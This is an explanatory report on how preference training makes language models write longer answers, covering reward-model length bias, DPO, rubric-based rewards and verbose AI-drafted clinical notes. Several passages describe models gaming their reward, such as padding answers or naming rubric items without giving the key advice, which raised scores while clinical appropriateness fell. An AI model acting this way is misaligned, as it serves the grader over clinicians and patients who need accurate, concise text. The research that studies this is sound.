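# Preference-trained language models in work where long output is costly

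## What preference training is and what a longer text costs its reader

Preference training is a routine stage of building a chat assistant, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, score or rank highly. Models trained this way often write more than the reader needs. The extra length matters little in casual conversation, but people have to read clinical notes, court filings, incident reports and alerts under time pressure and then act on them.

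Suppose a clinician has two minutes before the next patient, and a model has summarised that patient's record in 450 words when 150 would have been enough. At an average reading speed, the 450 words take 1 minute 53 seconds to read, which leaves about seven seconds to think about the patient. The 150-word version takes 38 seconds. The other 300 words are excess length, meaning text beyond the shortest version that still gives the reader what they need.

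Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same measure in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*. They collected 304 simple prompts and wrote a "minimal sufficient answer" for each, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. Across 76 models, the median excess over that baseline varied by an order of magnitude, so excess length depends a good deal on the choice of model, even before anyone tries to shorten the output.

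### How developers make an assistant

A developer starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages, answers in two sentences. The later stages made the text shorter in this example, so a model without them is not necessarily brief.

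Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the classic version of the later stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the system to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers the contractors would probably prefer. Finally, the assistant answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, but Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among its remaining mistakes.

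Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the target of the final step as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the model's behaviour has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The expression has no term for the reader's time, which affects training only through $r$. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, training will lengthen answers.

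Human comparisons are now just one source of $r$. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label at roughly a dollar or more as of 2026, and the same judgement from a strong model at under a cent. Feedback from a model judge, a language model that compares or grades other models' answers, has therefore become a default method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek was already using its own model, voting over repeated judgements, to give feedback on open-ended questions. Lambert reports that companies still regard human labels as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models are consistent but biased. For length, bias is a worse problem than noise, because if a model judge slightly favours longer answers, it does so consistently, and collecting more labels will not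 average the bias away.

Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria, each worth points, that a judge uses to grade an answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback in fields where answers can't be checked automatically, which include much legal and medical writing. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version of the method, an essential criterion carried a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall earned 0.9. A smaller model then judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the share of the total weight the answer earned.

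Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics partly because reward models built on preferences tend to rely on surface features such as length. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), 50 steps of training on rubric scores cut the average answer by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733. This was one small run, with 81 validation prompts and criteria written to test whether the model had followed instructions, but it shows that training against a judge does not always make answers longer.

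### Four costs to the reader

Borisov and colleagues count the energy and money that unneeded tokens consume among the drawbacks of verbosity. Whoever runs the model pays for these, but verbosity burdens the reader in other ways.

A longer text takes more time to read. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, 300 extra words take 76 seconds, so a clinician who reads 20 summaries a day, each 300 words too long, reads for an extra 25 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the extra time ranges from 20 minutes for a fast reader to 34 for a slow one. Brysbaert found that people read non-fiction more slowly than fiction (260 words a minute) and attributes this to its longer words. Drug names and statutory terms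 are long, so people probably read clinical and legal prose at speeds near the slow end of the range.

Few people under pressure will spend the 76 seconds. But Brysbaert found no evidence that readers can choose between different speeds, except by switching from reading to scanning. A clinician who gets through 450 words in one minute has therefore skipped some of them, and may overlook a needed fact. (This differs from an omission, where the fact is in the source material but missing from the output.) *Factors Predicting Information Overload During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Digital Age*, a 2025 study, summarises earlier findings that people with too much to take in become overly selective, ignore large amounts of it, and struggle to see how the details relate to the whole. How much a reader misses presumably depends on layout as well as length. A long summary with the urgent facts in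 its first two lines should do less harm than one with them at the end.

Anybody who signs a model's draft also has to check it, and a longer draft usually contains more statements to check. Suppose each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong and that errors are independent of one another. The chance that $n$ statements include at least one error is then

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which gives 18% for 20 statements and 33% for 40. The 1% is only an illustration, and independence is surely false in practice. A model that misreads one laboratory report may repeat the mistake in four sentences. For the same error rate per statement, clustering of that kind makes it less likely that a document contains any error at all, and more likely that a bad document contains several. The expected number of wrong statements doubles either way, from 0.2 to 0.4. All of this also takes the extra statements to be as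 risky as the needed ones. A bland closing line about follow-up is hard to get wrong, whereas an explanation nobody asked for, going beyond what the record supports, is easy to get wrong.

Finally, people often carry a text's padding into later documents. A clinician pastes yesterday's note into today's, a lawyer answers a brief point by point, and an engineer copies an incident summary into a ticket. If five colleagues later read the same 300 excess words from one summary, the total time spent reading them rises from 76 seconds to 7.6 minutes. Errors get repeated too, and a mistake that appears in three documents can look like three sources in agreement. Clinicians call the growth of notes through repeated, copied or unneeded text "note bloat". A trial that times only the first reader will miss all of these later effects.

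The shortest text is not always the best one. A clinician can still find a penicillin allergy at word 400 of a long summary, but not one that the 150-word summary leaves out. Some extra words also save time, such as a spelled-out abbreviation, or a note of which test a figure came from, which spares the reader a search through the record. Borisov and colleagues could fix a shortest sufficient answer because they asked for things like capital cities and one-line commands, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum. Reviewers would keep disagreeing about many patient summaries, because an anaesthetist and a physiotherapist need different information from the same record.

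### The length of a document and the number of documents

A nurse who receives 200 short alerts in a shift and a judge who receives one padded brief both have too much to read, but they need different remedies. Preference training affects the length of each text. The number of texts depends mostly on alarm thresholds, reporting rules and how many people are writing, although easier drafting may well increase it too.

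Twenty summaries of 450 words and sixty summaries of 150 words both come to 9,000 words, or 38 minutes of reading. The sixty also bring forty more interruptions and forty more decisions about what to open first, and shortening each summary would not remove these. Likewise, limiting the number of alerts does not help a clinician faced with a single bloated note. Much of the research on information overload varies how many items people receive and has little to do with the length of each, so the distinction matters when interpreting that evidence.

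### What research on information overload supports

*Information Overload in Emergency Medicine Physicians*, a case study of four National Health Service trusts in northern England, notes that information overload has no single agreed definition. The definition that best fits this subject dates from the 1990s and holds that overload occurs when dealing with the information takes more time than the person has. By that definition, the clinician with seven seconds to spare is on the verge of overload.

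In the standard model of information overload, performance follows an inverted U: it improves as information grows, reaches a peak, and then declines. The model comes from work in the 1960s by the psychologists Schroder and Streufert, who gave groups different amounts of information while they played a tactical game about invading an island. Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023) reviewed 57 articles that build on this work in *Information overload research in accounting*. They note that the original curve plots how many of a group's decisions built on one another, which doesn't measure whether those decisions were good.

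Iselin's 1996 refinement is more useful for long text because it separates relevant items from irrelevant ones. Relevant items help until the reader's capacity is full, and after that each further item does harm. Irrelevant items do harm from the first, because filtering them out takes effort. Most excess length is irrelevant, so if Iselin was right, any amount of it does some harm, though the harm from one unnecessary sentence may be far too small to detect.

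Hartmann and Weißenberger report that, in experiments, accuracy is likely to fall once the information load passes some threshold. Decision time rises, people feel more overloaded, and different people reach less similar conclusions. Most of the studies that looked at confidence found no significant change in it. This complicates evaluating a system by asking its users, who may complain about the volume and still be as sure of their answers as before. Hwang, Lin and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, pooled 31 experiments in which people tried to predict bankruptcies, and found that more varied information and more repeated information could each lower accuracy. The finding about repetition may not apply to padded prose, because repetition in this literature tends to mean the same financial indicator for a further year rather than a sentence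 restated in other words.

The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but its size in any clinical or legal setting is unknown. Most of these studies used numerical data, often financial ratios, and counted items rather than words. Their results also conflict in places. Hwang and colleagues did their analysis because earlier findings were inconsistent, and a 2023 review, *Dealing with information overload*, notes that some studies found less overload where there was more information, possibly because people differ in how well they cope with it. The threshold is the hardest finding to apply elsewhere, because an experiment on balance sheets doesn't show whether a hospital's clinicians start missing things at 200 words or at 600.

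## How preference training makes answers longer

Preference training can produce a model that writes much longer answers even if raters choose the longer of two equally good answers only slightly more than half the time. Two formulas explain why. One describes how developers train the reward model, and the other describes the assistant that results from training against that reward model.

### How a slight preference becomes a large one

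A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, where a rater has chosen a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. Developers usually assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). They then adjust the reward model to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

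Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is near zero when the winner's reward is far above the loser's, and it grows as the gap shrinks or reverses.

The formula does not mention length, but the pairs can bring it in. Take many pairs of equally good answers in which one answer is 100 tokens longer, and suppose raters choose the longer one in a share $p$ of them. If the reward model finds no other difference between the answers, the loss is lowest when the longer ones get an extra reward of

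$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is zero when raters choose the longer answer half the time, and 0.1 when they choose it 52.5% of the time.

The developer then trains the assistant on the objective given earlier. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give its exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The fully trained assistant gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty on drift, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Since $\beta$ is usually well below 1, dividing by it magnifies small rewards. With $\beta = 0.05$, an extra reward of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. If the assistant originally wrote the longer version 20% of the time and the shorter one 80%, it will now write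 the longer one 65% of the time. A stronger penalty reduces that figure to 40% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 23% at $\beta = 0.5$.

Together, the two formulas imply that the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 20. If raters chose the longer answer 55% of the time instead of 52.5%, the factor would be 55 instead of 7.4.

Real training will not follow this arithmetic exactly. Developers stop well before the optimum, and a reward model that adds 0.1 for the first 100 extra tokens may add nothing for the next 500. The example also assumes that the answers are equally good. The same amplification is useful when the longer answer wins because it contains something the reader needs. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can't easily separate the two cases.

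Repeated training can make the drift worse. Many developers now have the assistant write new answers, label them automatically, train on the labels and repeat the process. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes how a bias towards favoured features builds up over these rounds. In the example above, if each round started from the previous round's model, two rounds would multiply the odds by about 55. The paper's method keeps the mix of features close to that of the original human data, and it reduced length bias even though it was not designed to.

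### The same drift without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) reported in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the top ten models on a leaderboard of open models used DPO at the time.

DPO starts from the optimum above and solves it for the reward:

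$$r(x,y) = \beta\log m(y) + c(x)$$

Here $m(y)$ is the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before, and $c(x)$ comes from the rescaling and depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels when this expression goes into the comparison loss, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log m(y_w) - \beta\log m(y_l)\big)$$

Here the reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the change in the assistant's log-probability of giving it. For the equally good pairs where raters choose the longer answer 52.5% of the time, this loss is lowest when the longer answer's reward is 0.1 higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, that again makes the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one 7.4 times what they were before training.

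Park and colleagues measured the size of this effect. In dialogues from the AI developer Anthropic, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. A model with 2.8 billion parameters trained by DPO on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long on average. It also wrote longer answers at lower values of $\beta$, as the formula predicts.

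Many of those answers were far longer than is typical in the training pairs, so the model was extrapolating. The pairs contain little evidence about whether people would like a 200-token dialogue answer. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO limits drift only at the optimum, not during the training that leads to it, which makes overshooting easier.

Part of the extra length may come from the algorithm rather than the raters. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is sensitive to length. Roughly, this is because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same small change per token changes a long answer's term more than a short one's. Correcting for this sensitivity cut output length by 10 to 40% and improved performance on the paper's benchmarks.

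### Early evidence that length was driving the reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough of the early experiments in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, using a reward model each time, and compared answers from before and after training. They also measured how much of the improvement in reward remained when they compared only answers of similar length.

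| Preference data | Where the labels came from | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on a website | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | Generated automatically | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The Stack answers could not lengthen as much because they were already close to the length limit.

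Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, close to the normally trained model's 58%, 58% and 63%. On WebGPT the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the normally trained one, so the extra tokens improved the preference rate very little.

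That experiment doesn't show that longer text is always rated higher. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rate on WebGPT was 48%. Training for length, with a penalty on drift, evidently changed what the model wrote as well as how much. The simulated raters were also language models, which may have had their own length bias.

In 61.5% of comparisons, the WebGPT reward model picked the answer that people had preferred. After researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned from the raters mostly that longer answers tend to win.

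The models in these experiments were small by current standards, and developers have since worked on the problem. But the experiments still provide the clearest before-and-after measurements, because the researchers controlled the training and could change one part at a time.

### Why a rater might overlook the cost

Raters may favour longer answers because an extra fact is visible during the comparison and looks like a benefit, while most of the drawbacks of length come later and affect someone else. A rater compares two answers once, does not have to act on either, and is seldom the person who will later read the model's output at work.

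A summary with 300 excess words takes an extra 76 seconds to read. A rater who prefers it spends that time only once, but a clinician who uses the trained model spends it on every patient.

The known rating conditions are consistent with parts of this argument. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked answers to far more questions than they could have needed answered themselves. But the labels in such datasets record which answer the rater preferred, and neither Singhal and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measured how long raters spent or whether they would have chosen differently if they had needed the answer to make a decision.

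Singhal and colleagues' data also suggest that the argument is incomplete. Longer answers were preferred slightly more often in all three of their datasets, including the two without hired raters. The upvotes on Stack came from visitors to a technical site, many of whom presumably had a problem to solve, although extra text is little burden to someone who skims to the line of code they need. RLCD had no raters. Its creators produced the worse answer in each pair by prompting a model to be less helpful, and unhelpful answers may tend to be shorter.

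Model judges are an extreme case, since reading takes up none of their working time. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. This could be because the effort of reading slightly weakens human raters' preference for length, or because GPT-4 learned to favour length from its own preference training.

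Newer model judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges tested did, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, because the researchers had truncated the other, all five chose it 88 to 100% of the time. A judge that picks long answers may therefore be right in many cases. Anyone using a model judge should test it on pairs where the extra text is known to be padding, to find out which way it is biased.

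Experts do seem to consider the burden of a long answer when they have a particular reader in mind. Physicians wrote criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and one criterion quoted in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is that an answer should not bury a referral in verbose text. A direct test of the rater argument would give the same pairs of answers to two groups, one that only compares them and one that must use the chosen answer to make a decision under time pressure. Without such a test, the argument is a plausible partial explanation.

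### Length bias in current reward models

Developers of recent reward models have curated their data to remove the preference for longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this worked on five reward models, four near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model.

They first measured the rank correlation between an answer's reward and its length across RewardBench 2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that longer answers always score higher. They then ran a controlled test with school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of that answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

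| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length | Concise correct answer beats incorrect | Padded correct answer beats incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.611 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar, and it gave correct answers high scores mainly when they were padded. The four newer models have the opposite fault in this test. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, padding a correct answer cut its win rate against an incorrect one by 25 percentage points.

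This is compatible with the positive correlations in the same table, which pool answers to many different prompts. Those correlations can be positive without a length bias in the sense that matters here, if good answers are often longer or if prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high rewards.

Training mostly compares answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt in a set of everyday requests, the absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10. This is much weaker than the pooled figures, although the first formula above shows why even a weak preference can matter. The absolute value also doesn't show whether each model's rewards rose or fell with length.

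Current reward models still have length bias, but its direction depends on the model and the task. A developer's assurance that its reward model no longer favours long answers is not enough to predict how the assistant will write a discharge summary. An overcorrected reward model could lead the assistant to leave out information. Fein and colleagues' controlled test used mathematics, where extra explanation is never strictly needed, so its result may not transfer to a document whose reader needs 30 separate facts.

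### How rubrics can reward length

Rubrics were supposed to help with this, but how the judge's verdicts become a reward turns out to matter a great deal.

In November 2026, a team at the Korean company NAVER published a comparison of two ways of computing the reward from a rubric, which it had tried while training its medical model KMed-31B. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and the reward was the weighted sum. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating. After 200 training steps, the team tested both versions of the model on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations.

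Adding up the criteria one by one gave a score of 56.19, and the overall rating gave 50.50. After an adjustment that deducts points for long answers, the order reversed, with scores of 3.82 and 31.94. The order also reversed on a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, where the scores were 68.30 and 64.07 before the adjustment and 44.57 and 53.45 after it.

Training on the overall rating produced answers about half as long as training on the sum. The average lengths, estimated from the deductions on HealthBench Hard, were about 4,400 and 8,700 characters. These would take roughly three and six minutes to read at average speed, assuming six characters a word.

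The sum encourages length because each criterion can only add to the reward, except for any that penalise specific errors. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and an answer already meets 14. Another paragraph with a one-in-five chance of meeting one more raises the expected reward by 0.01, with no deduction for the reader's time. Further paragraphs can raise it in the same way until few unmet criteria are left. By the end of training, answers from the model trained with the sum met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% for the model trained with the overall rating.

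A judge giving one overall rating has less reason to raise it when an answer adds a minor point, and may lower it if the answer becomes tedious. NAVER's team suggests this as a possible explanation, which seems likely to be right. The training algorithm probably strengthens the effect. It compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary, so a 0.01 advantage can matter a lot when the answers otherwise score about the same.

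NAVER's team ran most of its configurations only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar pattern with three runs per method, after training a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum of its scores on medical criteria. Coverage, the share of detailed rubric points the model earned, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, judged by separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer made the right decision for that user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model also wrote four times as much after training. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

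Before any training, the researchers also edited answers to see what the summed reward favoured. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore gain more reward by mentioning relevant items than it loses by leaving out its most important advice.

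When the researchers halved the response limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. They call length "the vehicle, not the cause". Using one overall rating with the same criteria raised appropriateness to 36.7 without reducing coverage, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A model judge scored both measures, and practising clinicians might score the answers differently, though two other comparisons without any rubric also favoured the untrained model's medical answers.

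Summing criteria does not always have this effect. In the same experiments, appropriateness on writing tasks rose by 16 points. In the *Autorubric* run described earlier, answers became shorter, probably because extra text did little to satisfy criteria about following instructions. The risk seems greatest when a rubric is a long list of things to mention, as rubrics for clinical summaries often are.

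### Uncertainty as another cause

Models may also write more when they are unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, tested 14 models on questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible. They counted any longer answer as verbose. On average, Llama 3 70B gave verbose answers 14% of the time and Mistral 7B 74%.

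Some of the verbose answers repeated the question. Others were vague, such as "It is very large" in reply to a question about the size of a dataset, or listed several possible answers. On all five sets of questions, the models were more uncertain when they gave verbose answers, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to their words or by how much their answers to the same question disagreed. Verbose answers were also less accurate. On questions about research papers, the share of the correct answer they contained was 27.6 percentage points lower.

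This is a correlation, and hard questions could produce both the uncertainty and the extra words. The models are also old, and a difference between three and four tokens may not apply to a two-page clinical letter. Still, the finding addresses why the same model, after the same training, is brief on one question and wordy on the next, which length bias does not explain well.

Preference training could set a model's usual answer length, while uncertainty accounts for some of the variation between answers. The "long hedging answers" that Ouyang and colleagues noticed in 2022 might involve both. But current reward models would probably discourage the hedging. Fein and colleagues found that reward models ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer opened with an admission of doubt. If models still hedge, a preference for hedged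 answers is unlikely to be the reason.

If extra length often accompanies doubt, a tool that makes every answer equally short may deprive evaluators of a clue that the model was guessing. They would also have reason to check the wordy parts of a draft more closely against the source record.

### How much of the length comes from preference training

Nobody has established what share of a deployed system's length comes from preference training. Singhal and colleagues' models wrote 27 to 130% more after preference training, but they were small research models without the instructions and templates of a finished product. The differences among Borisov and colleagues' 76 models don't show the share either, because models from different companies differ in almost everything, including the example answers they imitated before preference training.

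Product choices could easily matter as much. A vendor may use hidden instructions to tell the model to be thorough. If a template has 12 headings, the model is likely to write something under each one, even when there is nothing to report under half of them. The vendor may also prefer long notes because they look impressive in demonstrations or support billing.

To separate these causes, researchers would need versions of one model saved before and after preference training. They would run both versions on the same records, with and without the product's instructions and template, and compare the lengths of the outputs. Usually only the developer has the earlier version.

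A hospital or law firm can do the other half of the experiment itself by changing the instructions and the template. If removing six headings from the template cuts a note from 450 words to 250, the template is the place to start. Preference training could still contribute, because a model trained to favour length may write more under each heading than another model would.

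## Clinical notes, summaries and messages

Clinical notes were lengthy before AI drafted any of them, and clinicians typed little of the text themselves. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, tracked 46 outpatient clinicians in the University of Pennsylvania's health system for nine months before giving them an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In that time the clinicians typed only 11.2% of the characters in their notes. The rest was dictated, pasted or, presumably, filled in from templates. Their notes ran to about 203,000 characters a week, or roughly 5,600 per visit.

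Emergency notes can be longer still. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,463 visits to Stanford's emergency department in which the physician did not use an AI scribe. The median visit produced 8,874 characters of notes. At six characters a word, that is nearly 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read. The physicians' median documentation time during the shift was only 3 minutes 35 seconds per visit. Nobody can type or dictate 1,500 words that fast, so much of the note must have come from templates and text elsewhere in the record.

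Clinical notes become bloated in large part because a writer can insert a block of text in a second or two, while colleagues have to spend time reading it. This imbalance predates AI drafting, which could make it worse.

In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) found that in 14 emergency departments in one US health system, 18.3% of the notes clinicians wrote without AI contained text copied forward from earlier notes. They say copying leads to outdated information, poor readability and possible safety risks, but they did not test for those effects.

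Clinicians spend a lot of time in electronic records, according to studies reviewed in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026). In one study, physicians spent 49.2% of their time on electronic records and desk work and 27.0% face to face with patients. In another, emergency physicians spent 43% of their time entering data and 28% with patients. Primary care physicians spent 28 minutes more in the record per eight hours of scheduled appointments in 2022–23 than before the pandemic. These totals include ordering tests, writing, and answering messages, so they do not show how much time clinicians lose to long notes, or how often they miss a fact because of one.

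### Whether AI scribes lengthen notes

In a study by Duggan and colleagues, clinicians used DAX Copilot, a scribe made by Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, for five weeks. Their weekly output of notes grew by 20.6%, to 244,000 characters. Adjusted for workload, specialty, experience and patient complexity, the increase was 15.5%. The share of text that clinicians typed fell from 11.2% to 7.9%.

These are weekly totals across all of a clinician's notes. Dividing the adjusted increase by the average number of weekly visits gives about 860 extra characters a visit, or roughly 170 words, since the count excludes spaces. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had volunteered or been nominated by their departments, so the estimate could easily be off. But *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes several studies in which clinicians also spent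 less time on notes while the notes grew longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports the same combination in a quality improvement study, with only a modest saving in median time.

Preiksaitis and colleagues, by contrast, found that notes were shorter when physicians used DAX Copilot, an AI scribe. They analyzed 10,344 emergency visits handled by 100 physicians between February 2025 and March 2026. Notes averaged 9,442 characters for the 1,881 visits in which physicians used the scribe and 11,087 for the others. Patients in the scribe group were also younger, less seriously ill and more often seen by video. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap from 1,645 characters to 690 (95% confidence interval 273 to 1,107). Reading 690 fewer characters saves about half a minute.

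Both studies used the same product, so the brand cannot be the whole explanation, although the software may have changed in the year or more between them.

A more promising explanation is that the scribe replaced different things. An emergency physician who normally fills a note with template text may include less of it when the scribe drafts four sections from the conversation. Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest something like this. Kashiouris and colleagues' data give it some support, since 9.4% of notes written with a scribe contained copied text, half the rate for conventional notes. But their departments used a different product, Abridge, and the figure counts any note with copied text, however little, so it does not show that the notes were shorter.

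In an outpatient clinic, by contrast, a clinician may have been writing a short history from memory, so the scribe adds details that the clinician would have left out. If a scribe tends to produce drafts of similar length whoever uses it, it will lengthen short notes and shorten long ones. The baseline note lengths fit this explanation, at about 5,600 characters a visit in Duggan and colleagues' clinics and 11,087 in Stanford's emergency department. It is still a guess, because the two studies may count spaces differently and their patients were very different. A hospital could easily test it by checking whether the clinicians with the shortest notes before a rollout had the largest increases after it.

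Selection could also account for some of the difference. Stanford's physicians decided visit by visit whether to turn the scribe on, and they may have chosen visits they expected to be simple. The researchers adjusted for acuity, age, number of diagnoses and area of the department, but physicians can often tell that a case will be simple from things these variables don't capture. Duggan and colleagues compared all of each clinician's notes before and after, which avoids this problem, but anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result.

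Neither study can show how much preference training contributed, because both tested a finished product.

Clinicians using the same product can also disagree about whether its notes are too long or too short. One of Duggan and colleagues' participants called its histories "quite wordy and unnatural", and another complained of having to delete redundant information. A third said that it sometimes reduced a long conversation to one or two short sentences. A clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* often shortened the history but accepted having to do so, saying "I would rather remove extra information than overlook something important." That preference is reasonable for the person editing the draft, who was in the room and knows what is extra, but it suits colleagues less well if the draft goes unedited.

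### Drafted replies to patients

Patients send clinicians messages through online portals, and some record systems now draft the replies. A draft has to save the clinician more time writing than it takes to read. Reading a 150-word draft for 38 seconds saves time if the physician would otherwise spend four minutes explaining a test result, but not if the reply only needs to say "Yes, Tuesday is fine".

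Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians edited AI-drafted messages. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the longest to edit individually, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many. An evaluation of only the difficult messages would therefore miss the largest block of editing time, which went to scheduling messages, where a draft has little to offer.

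The net effect on response times is uncertain. In *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026), the headline also reports no drop in clinicians' after-hours work, but the summary links adoption of the tool to longer turnaround. Both could be true if replies slowed across the whole group after adoption while individual physicians answered faster when they used a draft. In that case, the faster replies might reflect selection, since physicians may use drafts mainly for messages that are quick to answer.

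Patient Care Online (2026) reports on a larger project at Dartmouth, covering 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Drafts often needed editing, and a system called TADPOLE reduced the editing by 26% and improved accuracy by 33%. Less editing is a good sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean less work, because physicians must read a draft before deciding to leave it alone. They can also stop editing because they have stopped reading closely.

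### What happens when other models read AI-written notes

Language models, as well as people, now read much of the text in a patient's record. A hospital may use one model to write notes during a patient's stay and another to summarise the record at discharge. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how the first model's notes affect the second model's summary.

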